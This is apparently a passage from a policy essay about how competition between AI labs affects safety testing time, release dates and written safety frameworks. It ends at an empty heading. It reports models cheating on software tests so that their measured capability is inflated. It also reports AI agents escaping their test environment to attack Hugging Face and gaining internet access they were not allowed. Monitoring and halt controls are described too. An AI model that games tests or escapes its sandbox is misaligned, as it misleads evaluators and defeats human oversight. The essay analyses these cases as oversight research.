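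Counting publications wouldn't settle the matter either. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks, so a drop in papers could mean that researchers were doing less or that managers were approving less. Funding for outside research is easier to count, but the amounts are small. OpenAI announced that it gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, about as much as Sora reportedly lost in a week.

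*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need an agreed definition of safety work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research, so that labs can't hide capability work by relabeling it. Anthropic's 6% might be lower under such a rule. Measuring compute also gives little weight to work that relies mostly on people, such as judging whether a test result should stop a launch.

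When Anthropic published its 6% figure, it said it would expect its measurements to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. Those measurements also cover how much research AI does and how well people oversee it, so Anthropic may not have meant that safety's share in particular would rise. But the statement suggests that the company thinks its rivals affect at least some of how it works.

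## Testing time and release dates

After training a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, fixes some of the faults and gives outside testers access. Senior staff or advisers then review the results and decide whether to release the model. Labs usually publish a system card (Google calls it a model card) describing the tests and their results. A lab that is losing customers to a rival has a reason to rush these steps.

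Much of the testing work can start before the model is finished. Testers can prepare their tasks and look for faults in a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still changing. Several teams can test the same checkpoint at once. The release decision has to wait for the results. The system card can come out after the launch without delaying anything, so it is the easiest step to put off.

Testing a checkpoint works well if the model is far from having a dangerous ability, because a little more training is unlikely to close a wide gap. If the model is close, the final version needs its own tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much during a four-week test that the released version is no longer the one the testers saw.

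In November 2025, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received a first checkpoint on November 4 and a second on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, it said a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR calls this a two-week evaluation, but it had only two days to repeat the tests before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

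### Reports that testers get less time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's eight sources said testing had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

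OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

GPT-4 is a demanding baseline for comparing testing times. OpenAI started recruiting experts to probe it about seven months before its launch in March 2023, when the company had no close rival and this kind of testing was new. Testing times could have fallen somewhat since then simply because labs have become faster with practice.

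Automation can make tests faster, but it doesn't explain as easily a more specific complaint, that OpenAI left some tests out. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to find out how far they could be misused, for example to develop biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, included a result from this kind of test only for GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

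The sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek's R1 had come out less than three months earlier and may have added to the pressure, but the accounts describe an ongoing rush rather than one that began with a single release.

By July 2026, outside testers were making similar complaints, and some told reporters that they now got days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one capped connection to the model, so they can't run large tests even in the days they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced these problems to labs giving access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." The article doesn't name the labs or give the number of testers, so it's unclear how common the short testing periods are.

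### Published testing periods

System cards and testers' reports sometimes state exactly how long testing lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these periods in a table. miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. Many labs and testers don't publish a testing period, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

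| Model and launch | Outside tester | Testing period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
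| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks in the year to August 2025. It had at least two weeks with o3, which OpenAI was about to release when the Financial Times published its report. These figures and the report can both be true if OpenAI gave METR more time than it gave other testers. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between two flagship models, while its American counterpart had one week for each.

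Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 business days) before launch, though its active work took three weeks. The other periods in the table are all shorter.

Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short testing period can prevent a formal outside assessment. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, for a launch on February 5. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment. The public record doesn't show whether a competitor influenced the launch date.

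### Three launches under competitive pressure

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that testers had squeezed the checks for catastrophic risks into one week to meet it. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the newspaper a more reassuring account. The team had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with managers that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. Afterwards, the team told itself, "Let's not do it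 again," though the team member thought a week was enough to complete the tests.

The one week of testing relied on several weeks of preparation, so the number of days understates the work involved. Other outside testers had been working on versions of GPT-4o since early March. But the advisers also had little time to think, and rehearsals can't make up for that. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, 87 days after the launch. The case is good evidence that a fixed date left less time for testing, but much weaker evidence that Google caused this, since none of the people quoted mentioned Google's conference.

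Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It told Nolan and Kahn (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It published a six-page card on April 16 and a longer report in late June. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google publishes a detailed technical report only after a model family becomes generally available, so its policy didn't yet require one for a preview, even one that anyone could use.

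The missing card shows that Google published late, but Google may still have tested on time. Competition could explain the delay, as critics argued at the time. But the new US administration had also signalled that it would regulate AI lightly, which gave companies less reason to keep voluntary promises. Transformer noted that OpenAI's image generator came out at about the same time and took most of the attention, but nothing suggests that Google chose its release date because of that. Sixty British lawmakers later asked Google to publish exact testing timelines, which would have shown whether the tests were rushed (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

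GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days after its code red of December 2025, is the best evidence that competitive pressure can change a release date. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up because of competitors. Awesome Capital (2025), which reposted the article, also includes a remark that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. Fidji Simo told Kahn and other reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week.

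Some employees apparently wanted to postpone the launch of GPT-5.2 to improve the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025), which is different from wanting more safety tests. The business customers who tried the model before launch mainly tested how well it worked. miclchen's list has no safety-testing period for GPT-5.2, so an earlier launch could have reduced testing, or OpenAI could have finished its tests and been waiting for servers.

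### Whether releases cluster

If labs respond to each other's launches, their releases should bunch together. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, derives this from a model in which the first lab to release wins a larger share of the market, so each tries to release just before the other. Qi's best example is November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Qi describes this as four models in six days, but these dates span 12 days.

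Some bunching would happen by chance. If four labs each released models at random, once a month on average, all four would release within 12 days of each other once or twice a year. If they averaged one release every two months, it would happen about once in seven years. The gaps between OpenAI's and Anthropic's main releases around that time averaged about two months, so the November cluster looks unusual. But Qi picked it out after it happened, and a longer list of labs or a looser definition of a major model would make such clusters more common. Labs may also release together because they got the same new chips at about the same time or want to reach business customers before the end of the year.

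Labs can release models around the same time without any of them cutting testing. A lab could, for example, finish a model early, hold it until a rival makes an announcement, and use the wait for more tests.

Qi also predicts that gaps between releases shrink as more labs reach the frontier, and that a lab with a large improvement of its own waits longer to make the most of it. Qi's model doesn't quite support the idea that a rival's capability jump shortens a lab's next gap. When one firm is faster than the other, the slower one stops hurrying after the faster one releases, because it can no longer be first. A lab would need another reason to speed up its next release after a rival's jump, such as losing more customers every week it stays behind.

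### Gaps before and after two shocks

The next table compares the time between OpenAI's main releases around the launches of DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 3. The dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from 9to5Mac, and most of the 2024 and early 2025 dates come from miclchen.

| Shock | Gap before | Gap in which the shock fell | Next gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, January 2025 | 122 days (GPT-4o to o1-preview) | About 5 months (o1-preview to GPT-4.5) | About 2 months (GPT-4.5 to o3) |
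| Gemini 3, November 18, 2025 | 97 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1) | 29 days (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2) | 84 days (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4) |

After Gemini 3, the gap fell by 68 days, more than two thirds, and then almost returned to its earlier length. Gemini 3 may explain part of the drop, but most of it must have another cause. Even if OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 as late as December 31, the gap would have been only 49 days, and the shock would explain only 20 of the 68 days.

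The R1 row shows a different pattern, with a longer gap followed by a shorter one. Counting the smaller and specialised models that OpenAI released in between, including o3-mini and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would also change the gaps in both rows. Anthropic's releases don't show a speed-up after Gemini 3 either. It released Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3, but outside testing had begun before Gemini 3 came out. It then took 73 days to release Opus 4.6, compared with 56 days for the previous gap.

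Two shocks and a handful of gaps are too few to distinguish a rival's effect from ordinary variation, especially if the effect is only a week or two. Governments can also change release dates. The Information reported that in June 2026, Altman told staff OpenAI would start the GPT-5.6 release with a limited preview because the federal government had asked for one.

### Whether fewer days means weaker testing

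A lab can do the same amount of testing in fewer days if software does more of it. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a GPT-5-based monitor to search 385 test runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, so people reviewed those by hand instead of all 385, and they confirmed cheating in 14. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating in an earlier set of examples, so it would probably miss a few cases.

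Testers can also reuse earlier conclusions. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying, such as helping AI spread beyond human control, so for Codex-Max it mainly had to check that the improvement was modest. This saved work, but METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that it didn't verify independently.

Frequent releases make the change from one model to the next smaller, which is part of OpenAI's case for "iterative deployment", or releasing models gradually and learning from their use. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Fortune (2025) that this works best when a lab releases models very often. By that reasoning, a 29-day gap between releases could justify a short test, because less has changed since the previous model.

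Small updates can still go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable, and admitted that it hadn't caught the problem before launch. Small changes can also add up, so a tester who compares each model only with its predecessor may miss how far it has moved from the last model anyone tested thoroughly.

Models are getting harder to test as they become more capable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026, METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer tasks to keep up.

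Cheating by models during tests has made the problem worse. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven months later, a similar scoring choice raised the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither number reliable. Limited access doesn't fully explain this, because OpenAI had given METR unusually deep access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without some of its safeguards (METR, 2026).

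Extra days help most when testers need to design new tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. A week may therefore be enough for a small update to a familiar model but far too short for a model that existing tests no longer measure well, as Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 suggests. If stronger models keep making existing tests inadequate, a lab that keeps the same testing period will learn less from it.

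Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants to move external testing into the training period, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the lab before its release. The launch date would also matter less, because a lab in a hurry would have fewer tests left to cut, though it could still ignore the results.

### What a useful record would contain

Labs could settle much of this dispute by publishing the following for each release:

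- the planned launch date, every change to it and the reason for the change
- which versions each team tested, and how they differed from the one released
- the hours people worked and the computing power they used on each version
- which results the lab carried over from an earlier model
- which tests were unfinished at launch, and how long the people making the decision had to study the rest

The planned release date is the most important date for measuring how competition affects testing. If a lab brings a launch forward just after a rival's release, an analyst can compare the testing it had planned with the testing it did. Without the plan, the analyst can't tell whether the lab shortened its testing in response to the rival or had always planned a short test.

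Testing hours and the number of versions tested would measure how much testing a lab did, but not how good it was. To measure quality, outside testers could keep testing each model for a month after launch and count the serious faults that earlier tests had missed. If hurried launches had more of these faults than unhurried launches of similar models, that would be good evidence that the lost testing days mattered.

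## What labs' written safety policies say about competitors

A safety framework records what managers planned before a rival put them under pressure. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Because companies write these documents for the public and can rewrite them at any time, the documents are better evidence of what a lab wants to be free to do than of what it will do.

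### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

If another lab develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it set three conditions:

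- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other lab's, and it must share information that shows this.

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

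Most sudden increases in competition would not trigger this clause. OpenAI could not use it in response to losing customers to Google, or to Google releasing a better model, unless that model was dangerous and poorly protected.

When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without formally using the clause, and it might not have to announce the change. OpenAI has also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause covers Critical abilities, but OpenAI didn't explain whether it could use the clause to end a halt.

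OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among frontier developers. Three months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model anyone could download. The clause seems designed for releases like that, but OpenAI didn't name a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI revised its rules again in autumn 2026, after twice pausing some of its training. It now requires safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

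### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its footnote

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a danger threshold without adequate security. It could use temporary measures if they gave the same protection. If those measures failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it, depending on the problem.

Semafor described this as a binary trigger, but a footnote in Anthropic's policy contained an exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

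Anthropic's footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause because it applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold, and because it didn't commit Anthropic to staying more careful than the competitor.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several companies, not just one. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

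Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It made three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
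- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation managers are most likely to fear after a sudden increase in competition. A strong release by a competitor could also end Anthropic's clear lead, and with it the duty to delay. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the same behaviour, because a leader with a smaller lead can do less safety work without being overtaken.

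The rewrite also means that Anthropic no longer has to pause when it knows too little about its competitors, which it admits will often be the case. The old policy required a pause unless Anthropic could establish that a competitor was reckless. Under the new one, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that competitors are careful or far behind.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. It can still argue that its models add little to the danger other companies create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. The old footnote only required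 Anthropic to consult the trust, so requiring its approval is a stronger check. But Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock-market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A sudden loss of position doesn't explain the rewrite well, because Anthropic was winning business customers from OpenAI at the time. Another possible reason is that the old promise was about to become harder to keep. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold required a written case about the model's risks, not a pause, but higher thresholds would have required more. The rewrite is therefore better evidence that labs plan for lasting competition than that they react to shocks.

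In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In the July version, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the three commitments don't cover. It also repeated its February statement that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses alone while others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

### The clauses compared

Google DeepMind and Meta published policies with looser language in February 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework argued that some precautions lose much of their value unless all the relevant companies take them, and that the company's own use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Meta's Frontier AI Framework had no explicit competitor clause, but it reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.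 Read literally, that wording might exempt a model that only matched what a competitor's model could already do.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What the lab may weaken | What it must disclose | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another lab has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Leadership, advised by the safety group | Safeguards in that area | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | OpenAI would have to announce it |
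| Anthropic's footnote, until February 2026 | Another lab passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust | Required safeguards | The overall risk from AI | The policy's change log records no such reduction |
| Anthropic's argument about its own share of risk, since February 2026 | Anthropic judges industry-wide risk high and its own addition small | Chief executive and policy officer, plus the board and trust if the argument is important | Nothing specific, but it can proceed despite high overall risk | How it compares with competitors, how this affected the decision, the benefits, and its efforts to get regulation | It would have to appear in a Risk Report |
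| Anthropic's duty to delay, since February 2026 | A clear lead, or careful competitors | Anthropic, on its best judgement | The duty ends if the lead does | Nothing specific | None announced by mid-November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar rules | Google | Potentially any part of the framework | Nothing specific | Google could use it without an announcement |
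| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the catastrophe possible | Meta | The requirement to stop development | Nothing specific | Meta could use it without an announcement |

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to disclose the most, but they are also the easiest to criticise because they have described in detail how a competitor could change their behaviour. Google's policy has a single sentence on the subject, which allows the company to do more while committing it to less.

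### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic may already be facing the first test of its duty to delay. The July version of its policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably largely because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

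METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold earlier, by July 15, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2.

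Even so, Anthropic's duty to delay may not apply. Anthropic didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold for automated research, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". The duty also depends on Anthropic having clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all close competitors are careful. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a benchmark index in October, so a clear lead would be hard to show, and Anthropic could pass the threshold without having to delay anything.

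Anthropic would still have other work to do. It plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for signs of sabotage, systematically examine its models' behaviour, and run ambitious security projects. An outside expert would review its reports on this work. These measures take staff and computing power, so meeting the threshold could move resources towards safety without slowing the company's research.

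### Loosening a policy without mentioning competitors

A lab can relax its rules without a competitor clause. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the change minor and did not attribute it to a competitor.

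Changing a definition can have a similar effect. Before the rewrite, Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. It estimated that average progress increased effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase. By July 2026, Anthropic was also comparing progress with the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. If that pace were, hypothetically, 50-fold a year, the threshold would rise to 2,500-fold. The new definition may well measure AI's contribution better, but it could also mean that a lab reaches the threshold later.

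Some policies measure a model's danger against a fixed past baseline, which makes them harder to loosen. OpenAI judges whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's comparison for new biological weapons assumes the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 can't change either baseline. If the labs compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every careless release would make the next model look less dangerous.

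### The case for admitting that restraint has limits

Supporters of these clauses can argue that a lab under enough pressure would break an unconditional promise anyway, and that governments and customers would have relied on a safeguard that didn't exist. With a conditional promise, both know in advance when the lab's restraint will end, and governments have a reason to regulate before it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

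A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation. If Anthropic will match careful competitors, each competitor has more reason to be careful and to show it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back together if each can see the other doing so. Anthropic's condition about careful competitors works similarly, but it requires all of them to cooperate, so one careless lab removes Anthropic's duty to match the others.

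In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would, which weakens the claim that a lone pause achieves little. The model leaves out Anthropic's concern that a lab that pauses may lose some influence over laws and industry standards. Nobody has measured how large that loss would be.

### The case that the clauses lower everyone's standard

Critics can reply that under these clauses the least careful lab sets the standard for the rest. Suppose five labs have clauses like OpenAI's, and each finds that relaxing one safeguard would raise the overall risk by one percentage point. Each could decide that this isn't a meaningful increase, but if all five did it, the risk would rise by about five points. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless lab limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but its standard could still be low if the other lab's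 is very low.

Competitors can also see from these clauses that a lab's restraint has a limit. If a convincing commitment to caution slows others down, as in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, a company that reserves the right to drop its commitment loses part of that effect. Anthropic's old promise to show that its risks were low also made it harder for others to call such a duty impractical, since a leading company had accepted it. Anthropic still recommends this higher standard for the industry, but no company has to meet it.

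Every clause also depends on how managers judge their competitors. Managers who have just lost customers could overestimate a competitor's progress, or its carelessness, much as the biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated their chance of being beaten. OpenAI's policy, which requires rigorous confirmation, guards against this better than Anthropic's, which relies on the company's best judgement. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about Anthropic's promise to make a strong argument for safety: "They decide what is a good argument."

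The wording can't settle which side is right, because an honest lab and an opportunistic one could publish the same clause. On paper, OpenAI's clause is closer to an honest admission, since it keeps strict requirements as the default and requires the company to announce any exception. Anthropic explains its policy more fully but gave up more, because its default is now to continue. How a lab behaves when a careless competitor catches up would be much better evidence than either text.

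### What the law stops a lab from relaxing

Several governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates for the New York and Illinois laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Date of effect | Main duty on large developers |
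| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York, plus annual independent audits |

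California's law makes it harder for a lab to ignore its framework, but not much harder to rewrite it. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after its code red, so a lab working at that speed could relax a rule and launch a model before the public learned of the change. If the framework already contains a competitor clause, the lab can use it without violating the framework.

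These laws may also discourage firm promises. A company that writes "we will pause" can break the law by not pausing, so it takes less legal risk by publishing a goal instead. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had moved its safety goals into a separate roadmap to avoid violating the California and New York laws. Anthropic's stated reason was that ambitious but achievable public goals push the company to do difficult work. It also addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking its main safety policy would not necessarily break the law.

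The European duty is harder to avoid, because a company can't remove it by editing its own policy. The company must reduce its models' systemic risks even if its competitors don't. It can still argue about how much reduction is enough, and might point to what competitors do, but it no longer makes the final judgement alone.

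## When labs slowed down despite competition

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model while competing for the same business customers. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice. These decisions suggest that competition does not always make labs less cautious.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

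Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic therefore had some reason to be careful, even if the danger was smaller than the first headlines suggested.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost customers because of the restriction. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same month, yet in May Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the American firms that Ramp tracks. Anthropic might have grown even faster by selling Mythos to everyone, but it was already short of chips for Claude Code that spring, so it would have struggled to also serve a popular new model.

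A restricted release can also serve commercial ends. It advertises the model, uses fewer chips than a broad release, gives large organizations a reason to talk to the seller, and makes it harder for competitors to learn from the model's answers. Anthropic would have had these advantages even if Mythos had been harmless. Project Glasswing's stated purpose was to let organizations fix their software before similar models became common. That fits the safety explanation better, although the same organizations may also be valuable customers. A lab can keep using a restricted model in its own research, so holding back a release may not slow the lab down much.

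### OpenAI pauses training twice

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped using its most advanced models for research that let them run code or reach the internet, then resumed each kind of work once it was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

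OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The incident probably mattered more for the two-week pause, because the pause began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), and OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until August 7.

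As of OpenAI's August 18 announcement, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. Much of the work on Astra was waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also described a shift of resources towards safety.

OpenAI slowed down even though its main rival, Anthropic, did not. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

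The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model under test gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and trying again to break through its own defences. The August improvements had evidently not been enough to prevent the incident, which came about a month after OpenAI announced them.

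OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company's strongest models found further weaknesses when it used them to attack the new environment.

OpenAI has said that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but hasn't published an amount. The only cost with a figure is the 20% compute overhead for monitoring, which OpenAI says it won't pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't obviously lose business, since it was gaining market share on Anthropic that summer.

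Market share is a poor measure of how much a training pause hurts a lab, though, because customers buy models that finished training earlier. A two-week pause would show up months later, as a late or weaker model. Customers had little reason to notice in the short run, since OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the September incident and presented a new personal assistant on September 29, while the training pause was still in force.

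### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

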